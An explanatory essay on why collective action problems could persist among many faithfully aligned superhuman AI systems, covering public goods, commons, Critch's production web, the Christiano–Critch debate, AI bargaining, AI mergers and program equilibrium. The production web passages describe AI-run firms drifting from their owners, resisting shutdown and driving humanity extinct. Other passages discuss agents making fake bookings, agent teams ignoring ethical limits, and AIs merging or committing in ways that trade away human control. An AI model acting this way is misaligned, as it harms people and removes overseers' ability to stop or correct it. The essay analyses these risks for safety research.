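# Why collective action problems would persist among many superhuman AI systems, even if AI goes well

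## What is a collective action problem, and how could superhuman AI systems have one?

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party's best choice leads to a result worse for all than one they could have reached together. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied such problems mostly among people, firms and states, with overfishing, air pollution and arms races as the usual examples. But these problems can arise among any parties with their own aims when the payoffs are structured this way, even if no one is foolish or malicious. Many very capable AI systems, each serving its owner faithfully, could therefore have them too.

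*Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, explains that intelligent agents can each act rationally in their own interest and together produce outcomes that none of them wants. Making individual AI systems reliable is therefore not enough to avoid all risks from AI. The chapter applies this to AI developers and nations as much as to the systems themselves.

### A public good among a hundred parties

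A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed to it. Clean air and national defence are standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. One person's use of such a good leaves as much for everyone else, and it is hard to exclude people who did not contribute. How hard it is to exclude them often depends on technology. For example, a broadcaster can move from open airwaves to cable and start charging viewers.

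Suppose that 100 parties each have 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a common fund. The fund multiplies all contributions by 5 and divides the total equally among all 100 parties, including those that gave nothing. If *k* of the other 99 parties give, a party ends with 5(*k* + 1)/100 if it also gives, or 1 + 5*k*/100 if it keeps its unit. Keeping the unit is better by 0.95 no matter what the others do, because a party gets back only 0.05 from the unit it gives. So if every party wants the most for itself, they all keep their units and end with 1 each, even though they would each have ended with 5 if all had given.

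A party that benefits without contributing is a free rider. If 99 parties give and one does not, the free rider ends with 5.95 and the others with 4.95 each. The 99 could retaliate by withdrawing their own contributions, but they would then lose far more than they lost to the free rider. The encyclopedia's entry also describes this difficulty. If only 21 parties give, each of them ends with 1.05, slightly more than if nobody had given, and the other 79 end with 2.05 each. A coalition of 21 could therefore gain by going ahead alone, but each member would do better as one of the 79.

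In general, with *n* parties and a multiplier *m*, the trap exists whenever *m* is greater than 1 and smaller than *n*. With the same multiplier of 5 but only four parties, there is no trap, because each party gets back 1.25 units for every unit it contributes, so even a selfish party will contribute.

Now suppose each of the hundred parties hands its decision to a superhuman AI system that does exactly what its owner wants, and each owner wants the most for itself. The system arrives at the same 0.95. Greater intelligence makes the calculation more reliable but doesn't change the payoffs. Different rules would help. If the hundred parties vote on whether everyone must give or nobody gives, each compares 5 with 1 and votes for giving, because a voter who gets the good must also give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a vote turns the dilemma into a simple coordination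 problem, provided the voters agree that the good is worth having. Someone must also collect from those who vote yes and then don't give. Much of the help superhuman systems could provide depends on whether they can bring about such rule changes more easily than people can.

### Commons, races and assurance

Not every collective action problem has the payoffs of the common fund, and a cure for one kind may do nothing for another.

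In a commons, the parties take too much from a shared resource rather than contribute too little to it. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal collects all the proceeds from it, which Hardin counted as nearly +1. The overgrazing counts as −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of it. He keeps adding animals, and so do the others, until the pasture fails. The remedies limit access, and private property may be enough where someone can fence the resource. Air and flowing water can't be fenced, so Hardin wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", in the form of laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

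A race is a contest for relative position. If two rival states both double their arsenals, neither has gained on the other and both are poorer. John Stuart Mill's argument about working hours, which the encyclopedia's entry retells, is similar. All workers might be better off with a nine-hour day, yet each would gain from working a tenth hour if most of the others stopped at nine. Competitors in a race have no shared resource, like a pasture, that they could divide among themselves. The solution is a limit that binds all of them at once, such as the law Mill defended. Where competitors can hide what they are doing, the limit does little without inspection.

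An assurance problem is milder, since each party will act if it is sure that the others will. Suppose the fund in the example pays out only if all 100 parties give, and contributions are otherwise lost. A party that keeps its unit has 1 for certain, while a party that gives ends with 5 if everyone else gives and nothing otherwise. Nobody can free ride, but each party needs to be very confident in the others before giving makes sense. If each of the other 99 independently has a 98 per cent chance of giving, the chance that they all give is only about 13.5 per cent, and a contribution returns 0.68 on average, less than the unit given up. At 99 per cent it returns about 1.85, so a difference of one percentage point can determine whether giving is worthwhile.

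Good information about the others' intentions can therefore solve an assurance problem without any penalty. It would not help in the original version of the fund, where a party gets 0.95 more by keeping than by giving, even if it knows the other 99 will give. David Hume described both situations in 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can hardly manage it, because each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

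### What "AI goes well" assumes

A principal is the person, firm or state that an AI system acts for. A system is aligned if it does what its principal wants. Some writers use the word more broadly, but in this sense a system can be perfectly aligned with a shipping company and indifferent to everyone else. In the hundred-party example, a single system acting for all hundred principals would put every unit into the fund, while a hundred aligned systems, each acting for one selfish principal, would put in none.

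A multipolar world contains many powerful AI systems and principals, none of which can dictate to the rest. Its opposite is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that uses up the resources being competed for.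 He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. Whether that would be desirable is disputed, since a singleton that turned bad would ruin the whole civilisation.

In this report, a good outcome means a future with aligned AI systems, no AI takeover, no great war and wide prosperity. The report assumes such a future, in a multipolar world with many superhuman AI systems, but does not predict it. One of the organisers of a 2025 workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected. The assumption is useful because, if things still go badly in such a world, it rules out the familiar explanations of disobedient machines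 and general poverty.

Even if AI goes well, widespread prosperity could coexist with large inequality and disputes over things that wealth can't make more plentiful. Rivals could avoid a major war and still be arming. Aligned systems would take on the disagreements of the people or organizations they act for, who might be unable to verify whether others are keeping their promises.

It also does not determine how much principals care about one another. The public-goods example gives a rough idea of how much they would have to care for their systems to give. A party that gives a unit loses 0.95, and the other 99 parties gain 4.95 in total. A principal who values other people's gains at a fifth of its own would want its system to give, since a fifth of 4.95 is 0.99, which is more than the 0.95 lost. If the principal valued those gains at a tenth of its own, they would count for only about 0.5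 and an aligned system would keep the unit, so the collective action problem can persist even when principals care moderately about one another.

### From Olson to the post-AGI workshops

After Hume, Vilfredo Pareto stated the problem in full generality, but his statement appeared in a four-volume work and had little influence. The economist Mancur Olson made the problem central to the study of politics in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. Before Olson, scholars had commonly assumed that people with a shared interest would act to further it, just as individuals further their own.

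Olson added that this holds even when the members agree unanimously about the common good and how to achieve it. If superhuman AI systems all reached the same correct view of what would be best for everyone, disagreement would no longer be an obstacle, but each system would still have the same incentive to hold back.

He partly exempted small groups. Their members may voluntarily provide some of a shared good, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the larger members tend to contribute more than their share. So a world with five AI powers could behave quite differently from one with five million independent systems.

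The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Together with Hardin's essay, it seemed to leave a choice between private owners and a coercive state. Ostrom challenged that view in her 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*. She examined fisheries, irrigation works and pastures whose users had made rules and enforced them on one another, in some cases over very long periods, and drew a set of design principles from the arrangements that lasted. Her cases are consistent with the arithmetic, but they show that people who can talk, watch each other and punish breaches often change the payoffs in time to avoid ruin.

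Bostrom's 2006 note on the singleton extended the subject to the far future. In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander gave it a popular image in "Meditations on Moloch", which uses the name of a devouring god for the process by which competitors sacrifice one thing they value after another, because those who refuse lose to those who do not. One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that he is too pessimistic and suggests that assuming people are 95 per cent selfish, instead of wholly so, is nearly enough to solve the problem. But if the remaining 5 per cent is the weight a party gives to the others' gains, it is too little in the common fund example, where it adds about 0.25 to the value of giving, against a cost of 0.95. The same weight would suffice if the multiplier were 20 instead of 5. So the reply is more convincing when cooperation is very productive than when the gains are modest.

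At a series of workshops, researchers began to consider this problem in a future where AI goes well. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first in July 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference ICML. In the opening talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. According to Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), one version of the worry is that competition leads to worse results for everyone.

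Two other talks at the workshop contradicted each other, according to the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. Morgan MacInnes argued from history that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell answered with a model from evolutionary game theory in which two states have an equilibrium that maintains welfare. (An equilibrium is an arrangement that no party gains by leaving on its own.) His result covers only two states, and Olson expected trouble when the number of competitors grows from two to many.

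According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, legal scholar Kirthana Singh Khurana argued that corporations and AI systems present a similar difficulty, because society must constrain both to act consistently with the public good. A company can pollute a river while faithfully serving its shareholders, and an AI system could similarly harm others while faithfully serving its user.

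The organisers planned a second workshop for December 2025 in San Diego and a third for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. The questions in the announcement of the third, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, include whether any equilibrium preserves human values that confer no competitive advantage, and what it would look like for AI systems to be economic actors in their own right. The listed speakers include Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Seb Krier on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale". Krier's title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who held that the parties to a harm such as pollution could settle it by bargaining if bargaining cost them nothing.

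## Why is it not enough that each AI system serves its owner well?

Suppose ten owners share a river that carries away their factories' waste. Each unit of use earns the user 10 but costs all ten owners 3 each. Each owner's AI system calculates that its owner gains 7 by using the river, however many others use it, so all ten systems use it. Each owner then earns 10 and bears ten costs of 3, ending at −20. If nobody had used the river, each would have ended at 0.

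None of the systems has made a mistake or disobeyed. If one held back while the other nine carried on, its owner would end at −27 instead of −20 and could reasonably complain that the system had served them badly.

As with the common fund, more capable systems would not help, and here they could make things worse. If better systems can use two units in the time one used to take, each unit still brings its owner a private gain of 7, so the systems use both and every owner ends at −40. More loyalty has a similar effect. If each system carelessly missed half its chances to use the river, the owners would end at −10 on average, compared with −20 if the systems were perfectly diligent.

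The trap again depends on how many owners there are and how much they care about one another. If everyone used the river, three owners would each come out slightly ahead, but four would each lose. Among ten, a faithful system would leave the river alone only if its owner gave each of the others' losses more than about a quarter of the weight they gave their own.

As part of serving its owner well, a superhuman system could foresee the −20, warn the owner and propose that all ten owners stop using the river. But an owner who agreed and then used the river anyway would end at +7, while the other nine would each end at −3, so the owners would need some way to ensure that everyone keeps the agreement.

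### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch told a much darker story about competition, in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause.

The story begins with software that helps managers run a company. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that automate less fall behind. Largely automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. It can run without input from outside companies. One member adapts the software to do engineering, and within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.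 Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.

Meanwhile, goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that the companies do any harm. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

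In Critch's second version of the story, engineers automate their work before managers do. In a third, some banks automate and keep the companies' business, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. When people ask officials to shut the web down, governments find they can't do it without a civil war. A fourth version, about automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency, follows a similar course in little more than a year.

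Every version of the story ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure to produce. He calls this pressure a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a control loop, which uses feedback to return a process to its course after a disturbance. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and whoever is in front chooses the way. In the production web, the outcome doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers automate first, or on whether companies bypass the banks or the banks automate themselves, because faster producers still displace slower ones, including humans.

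If he is right, correcting one company or one AI system at a time may not be enough, because others will carry out the same steps. He suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and reducing the competitive pressure. He considers both measures valuable and arguably necessary. He doesn't think all such processes are harmful, and he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

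### Which steps need misaligned systems

Most of the early steps require only that AI systems serve their owners faithfully. A manager adopts profitable software, a bank automates to keep its customers, and a country relaxes its rules to keep its industry. Each does what is best for itself given what the others do. If they would all have preferred a slower pace, they are in the same position as the owners on the river.

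Unlike the earlier steps, the later ones require the companies' goals to differ from their shareholders' interests. This is true when the companies stop benefiting people who no longer have power over them, and again when they resist attempts to stop them. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which training tuned for productive business practices. Such a company pursues what used to serve its shareholders, and it can keep pursuing this after it stops serving them. An aligned company would shut down its factories if its owners told it to.

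The depletion of air and water is harder to classify. A million aligned companies could each take a little from a shared supply, just as the ten factories use the river. But their owners need air and water to survive, and their systems would warn them. The supply would run out only if the owners failed to reach an agreement even with their own lives at stake.

### Christiano's objections and Critch's answers

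Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, challenged the story in the comments. He asked at what point in it an aligned firm would use its resources against its shareholders. Such a firm would automate fully, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as any other. Competition forces firms to produce and reinvest, but it doesn't determine what they finally do with the wealth. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned system would work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to the board.

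Critch answered with a scenario in which an automated chief executive checks in with its board at first. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. One reason Critch gave is antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors.

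Christiano replied that this system is clearly misaligned, since it keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. He and Critch were partly using "aligned" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he pointed out that the systems in the story fail by a large margin, because they know of something much better for their owners and don't do it.

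Another commenter noted that companies aim to increase the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor in which they also own shares. On the river, a person who owned a tenth of every factory would want all ten to stop polluting. But if ten AI systems each maximised the value of one factory, the factories would keep polluting, even though all ten systems worked for the same person. So the answer to Christiano's question depends partly on whether an AI system serves the company or its owners.

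Christiano also asked why any of this would be different from humans trading. People who produce more gain influence, yet most of what they make still ends up as things people want. He expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among people, and thought research on existing human institutions would generally be more useful than most technical work on groups of AI agents. Critch disagreed and said the problem for AI systems is different in kind. He believed technical inventions could change how parties cooperate, and gave contracts that run automatically as code as an early example. That is a good reason to do that technical work, but it doesn't show that AI systems would face a different kind of problem.

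Critch suggested that the parts of each society that specialise in production might become very good at bargaining with one another and together overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano tested the idea on makers of the same product in the United States and China. An American firm that shared its know-how freely with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for it, so he saw no reason why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But aligned systems with other goals could also make such deals, so these deals don't explain why production would win.

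Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how far a party would fall behind if it wanted anything besides growth. Christiano estimated that a party saving 95 per cent of its income, in a world where the average was 99 per cent, would lose about half its share of the world while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third. The decline is slow either way, and Christiano thought that keeping people safe and well off would take only a small part of a rich economy. Critch thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on, while AI was still transforming the economy.

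Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term effects of AI, sided with Christiano. He pointed out that a few governments control much of the world economy. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly two-fifths of it. He argued that aligned advisers would tell those governments that unregulated competition was about to kill them, and that the governments are few enough to bargain. He allowed that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers first, and that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put at least a 10 per cent chance on two or more cultures causing human extinction this century by racing each other, and at most about 3 per cent on a takeover by a single power.

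Christiano and Shulman make the stronger argument about the ending. The ending requires systems that either disregard their owners or fail to agree when everyone's survival is at stake, and Critch doesn't show why aligned systems that could see the danger would fail to agree. But Christiano agreed that an aligned system doesn't automatically bargain successfully, and the ten owners end at −20 if their systems merely fail to bargain. Critch's account of the boards is also believable, since each board could knowingly give up some control because its competitors had. If AI goes well, the more likely result is therefore a loss that the owners survive and regret. The size of that loss depends on how many agreements superhuman systems can reach and keep.

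### If every system shared one impartial goal

Now suppose all ten systems have the same goal, the total welfare of the ten owners. Each counts a unit of use as 10 gained and 30 lost, so it leaves the river alone. Their goals no longer conflict, so they don't need penalties to keep one another from cheating.

The systems would still know different things. Perhaps one factory has an unusual use for the river that is worth 50 to its owner, and only that owner's system knows about it. The other systems can trust its report because that system has no motive to exaggerate. But it has to send the report in time, and the others have to take it into account. When there are too many facts to share, or a decision can't wait, each system acts on only some of the relevant facts.

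Better communication and better prediction would both reduce this problem. But Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that prediction has limits even for a superintelligence. When many capable systems enter the world at once, they create situations for which there is no past data, and the possible combinations of behaviour soon become too numerous to model. People and machines may also change what they do because they expect to be predicted. This last problem would be smaller among systems that share a goal, since they have no reason to outwit one another, but the people around them would still react.

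A shared goal may also fail to single out one plan. Suppose the first use of the river is now worth 40 to the group and any further use is worth nothing, while each use still costs the group 30. The best outcome is for exactly one of the ten systems to act, which gains 10, but it does not matter which one. If they all act, the group loses 260. If the systems are identical and must decide at the same moment without communicating, their best strategy is for each to act with a probability of about 3 per cent, which gains only about 1.5 on average. A list numbering them from one to ten would be enough to gain the full 10, because the first system on it could act alone.

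It is harder to get a whole society to settle on the same plan. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the same people and incentives can usually support several stable patterns of behaviour, some much better than others. The timing or scale of a new AI system can tip a society from one pattern into another, and habits and infrastructure can make it hard to go back. The researchers argue that even a perfectly aligned system could tip a society into a worse pattern. Systems with a shared goal would at least have reason to move to a better pattern together, but they would have to recognise it first.

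Before anyone could build such systems, people would have to choose the goal, and even impartial people could disagree about it. Suppose one plan gives nine owners 10 each and the tenth nothing, while another gives all ten owners 8 each. The first has the higher total, 90 against 80, but the second is better for whoever is worst off.

Many such choices would come up. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that an AI system could follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can differ. He also cites results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, showing that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. He finds it more plausible to give AI systems principles that come from a fair process than to look for one correct set of values, but people would then have to agree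 on what makes a process fair. He adds that AI systems may change people's values, so a goal that suited everyone at the start might not suit them later.

If owners disagree about the goal, each has a reason to push for the version that favours them before the systems start running. The conflict is then between people, who may have no better way to settle it than they had before. Relying on one goal is also risky. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a single aligned optimiser is a single point of failure. The same would be true of many systems given the same slightly mistaken goal.

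### Does individual alignment add up?

Several papers from 2026 argue that AI systems that are each aligned can still behave badly as a group. Großmann summarises the claim as "alignment does not compose". He argues that if developers treat a system's alignment as grounds for releasing it, that alignment has to survive interaction with other aligned systems. If the group needs a separate check, then aligning each system has not guaranteed that the group is aligned. The same problem arises when groups of AI systems interact with companies, governments and changing incentives, so someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

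Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. To secure seats for their users, the systems make bookings that nobody intends to keep. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match demand that doesn't exist. As in the river example, every system does exactly what its objective requires, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

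Market competition may not correct this by driving users away from services that leave everyone worse off. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperation only when the parties meet repeatedly and recognise one another, and when cheating damages their reputation or is punished before it does too much harm. AI systems often deal with one another anonymously or through intermediaries, and developers can retrain them or deploy them through shell companies that hide who is responsible.

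Problems can also arise inside a single organisation. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical rules less well. They attribute this partly to the division of labour, because an agent working on a narrow part tends to overlook ethical limits on the whole task. Aligned agents also failed to correct misaligned ones.

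Other papers look at how agents influence one another. Bajaj and colleagues argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) that the order and structure of agents' exchanges can matter more than how well each agent behaves alone. De Marzo and colleagues argue in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) that agents who conform to those around them can move a whole population away from the position each would have taken alone. They conclude that safety research needs sociology, network science and the study of institutions as well as computer science.

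These findings support the general claim but are weaker evidence about owners with conflicting interests. Großmann notes that the studies define alignment differently and that none shows its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Shen and colleagues, for example, measured how well the results followed ethical principles. If "aligned" means only that a system does what its owner wants, a team that earns more and follows ethical principles less closely may serve its client better while harming other people. Forgetting ethical limits and being sensitive to speaking order also look like weaknesses that more capable systems might overcome, whereas the systems on the river make no errors that greater ability could correct.

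A group may work well even when its members are unreliable. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human organisations can function without everyone having a good character because they separate duties, limit who sees which information, and have people check one another's work. The paper applies the same methods to a team of AI agents, one of which checks whether the evidence supports what the others have written. But that team has a designer who can impose the rules. Ten independent owners would have to agree on the rules themselves, and each would still gain 7 by breaking them if nobody could enforce them.

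## What could superhuman systems agree on that people cannot?

The ten owners on the river would all gain if they agreed to stop using it. People in their position often fail to agree because talks are slow, lawyers are expensive and nobody can be sure what the others will do. Superhuman AI systems could remove many of these obstacles, so collective action problems might fade without anyone becoming less selfish.

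The Coase theorem is the classic version of this hope. If bargaining costs nothing and rights are clearly defined, the parties will keep making deals until no further deal could benefit some of them without harming others. In the simplest cases, they reach the same efficient result no matter who held the rights at first.

### Neighbours with AI delegates

Suppose a carpenter wants to run a saw on Saturday mornings. Sawing is worth 40 to her, and quiet is worth 20 to each of her three neighbours. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, she would have to pay them at least 60, so the saw stays off. If she has a right to make noise, each neighbour can pay her 15 to stop. She then gets 45 instead of 40, and each neighbour pays 15 for something worth 20. The saw stays off in both cases, and the rights only determine whether the neighbours pay for quiet.

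Now suppose the talks take time and trouble that each of the four people values at 10, or 40 in total. Quiet is worth only 20 more than sawing, so a deal isn't worth arranging, and if the carpenter has the right to make noise, she saws. The town could ban sawing on Saturdays, but the ban would do harm in a week when she has a rush order worth 100, since the neighbours would have accepted any payment over 60 to let her saw.

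Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), expects personal AI delegates to make such talks almost free. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Each delegate would represent its owner's wishes in detail, such as allowing loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, and could settle terms with millions of other delegates in a moment. A delivery truck's delegate would face a "clean air fee" for a street where a child has asthma, and would pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed the fastest route to hospital, the other delegates would drop the price, because their owners want her to get there. The carpenter's saw would stay off on ordinary Saturdays and run on the morning of the rush order.

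Easy negotiation doesn't prevent free riding, though. If the carpenter has the right to make noise, one neighbour could refuse to pay and hope to enjoy the quiet that the other two buy. Those two would have to pay her at least 20 each, which is all the quiet is worth to them, so the deal would probably fail. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, one resident might demand an absurd price. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which residents privately enter the least they would accept and software turns their answers into a single offer. He argues that overstating this minimum would risk the deal without raising anyone's payment. Whether that is true depends on the club's rules, because only the residents know what the deal is really worth to them.

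Others also expect the cost of bargaining to fall. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, predicts that such costs will fall dramatically in digital markets, with results that depend partly on whether agents work within one platform or across several. A reader of Krier's essay objected that some of these costs are useful, because bearing them shows how much people want something. For example, AI has made it trivial to send hundreds of tailored job applications, which makes it harder to match people with jobs.

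Before any delegate can bargain, someone has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier calls this a constitutional choice. It can also change the outcome, because a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute at a low price because he needs the money. Krier would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it. His scheme also needs delegates that are loyal to their owners, and a court that can step in if the trucking company refuses to pay. Ten factories in one country have such a court, but ten sovereign states do not. Krier also concedes that a government can always break a bargain with its own citizens. He excludes dangers such as a man-made pandemic from the scheme, because he thinks the state should prohibit them rather than price them.

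### Merging into one agent

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep the merged company's managers working in their interest. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AI systems could merge without this last problem. They would build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own goals, check during construction that it really has that goal, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

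To see where the weights come from, suppose that one system wants forests, another wants farms, and there are 100 plots of land. If they compete, the contest ruins 20 plots, and the forest system ends with 48 and the farm system with 32. Suppose also that each system values an extra plot less the more it already has, so that its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its plots. If *w* is the weight on forests, the merged system chooses the number of forest plots, *x*, that maximises

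*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(100 − *x*),

and the answer is *x* = 100*w*. The forest system will refuse any weight below 0.48, and the farm system will refuse to let forests have more than 0.68. Any weight in between leaves both better off than competing, and an equal split of the 20 saved plots gives 0.58.

The systems would also have to agree on how to measure their goals, because doubling the scale of one goal has the same effect as doubling its weight. If each goal only counted plots of land, the merged system would use all the land for the goal with the larger weight. If the systems have different beliefs about the world, they would need to compromise on those too. Dai suggested averaging their probabilities as well as their goals.

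The weights depend on what each party could get without merging, so they reflect strength rather than need. On the river, a merged system that weighted all ten owners equally would stop all use. But suppose one owner is strong enough to demand a weight of 0.4. A unit of use by that owner then counts as a gain of 4 (0.4 times 10) and a loss of 3, so the merged system allows it unless it can compensate the owner in some other way. If it allows the use, the strong owner ends at +7 and the other nine at −3. All ten have reason to accept, since each would end at −20 without the merger, but the group still loses a total of 20 that it could have avoided.

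The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could retire comfortably among far more capable robots, provided the robots used the same law among themselves as with people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. He also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. An owner who insists on keeping control might then miss the gains from merging and fall behind owners who give up control.

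A merger requires goals that the parties can find and read. In a neural network, whatever serves as a goal may be spread over billions of parameters and mixed with everything else the network has learned. The parties must also be able to watch the new AI being built, know roughly what each would get without a merger, and be willing to hand over everything they have. Dai thought that if all this is possible, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. He also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a combined goal. They would need a trusted third party to check the rewriting, so the process might stop when only two blocs remained.

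### Programs that read each other

Systems that stay separate could still bind themselves to agreements. DiGiovanni writes in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. Game theorists have studied one kind of commitment in detail, in which each party lets the other read the program that will make its decisions.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet only once both defect.

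*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes a version of the game that the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is called a "program equilibrium". The players cooperate even though they will never meet again and nobody punishes defectors afterwards.

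The same device would work for the hundred parties and their common fund. If each party's program contributes only when the other 99 programs are identical to it, everyone contributes and ends with 5 units. If one party submits a different program, the others keep their units and that party ends with at most 1. But a single faulty program also leaves everyone else with 1.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) explains why exact matching is brittle. Two programs can behave identically and still defect against each other because they are written in different programming languages. Programmers could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but they would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. A program could also run the other to see what it does, but if both do this, neither finishes.

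Barasz and colleagues' solution is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out the alternative in which both fail to find a proof and defect. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a sentence would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the sentence itself.

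If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, it would show each FairBot that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate. The formal system can prove this implication from the two programs alone. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

FairBots written in different languages can cooperate too, and so can some that use different formal systems. As long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but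 defects against programs that always cooperate, so a principal whose system always cooperated would get nothing when facing it.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is large enough, but defect if it is too small. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), software has now checked this kind of cooperation; Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

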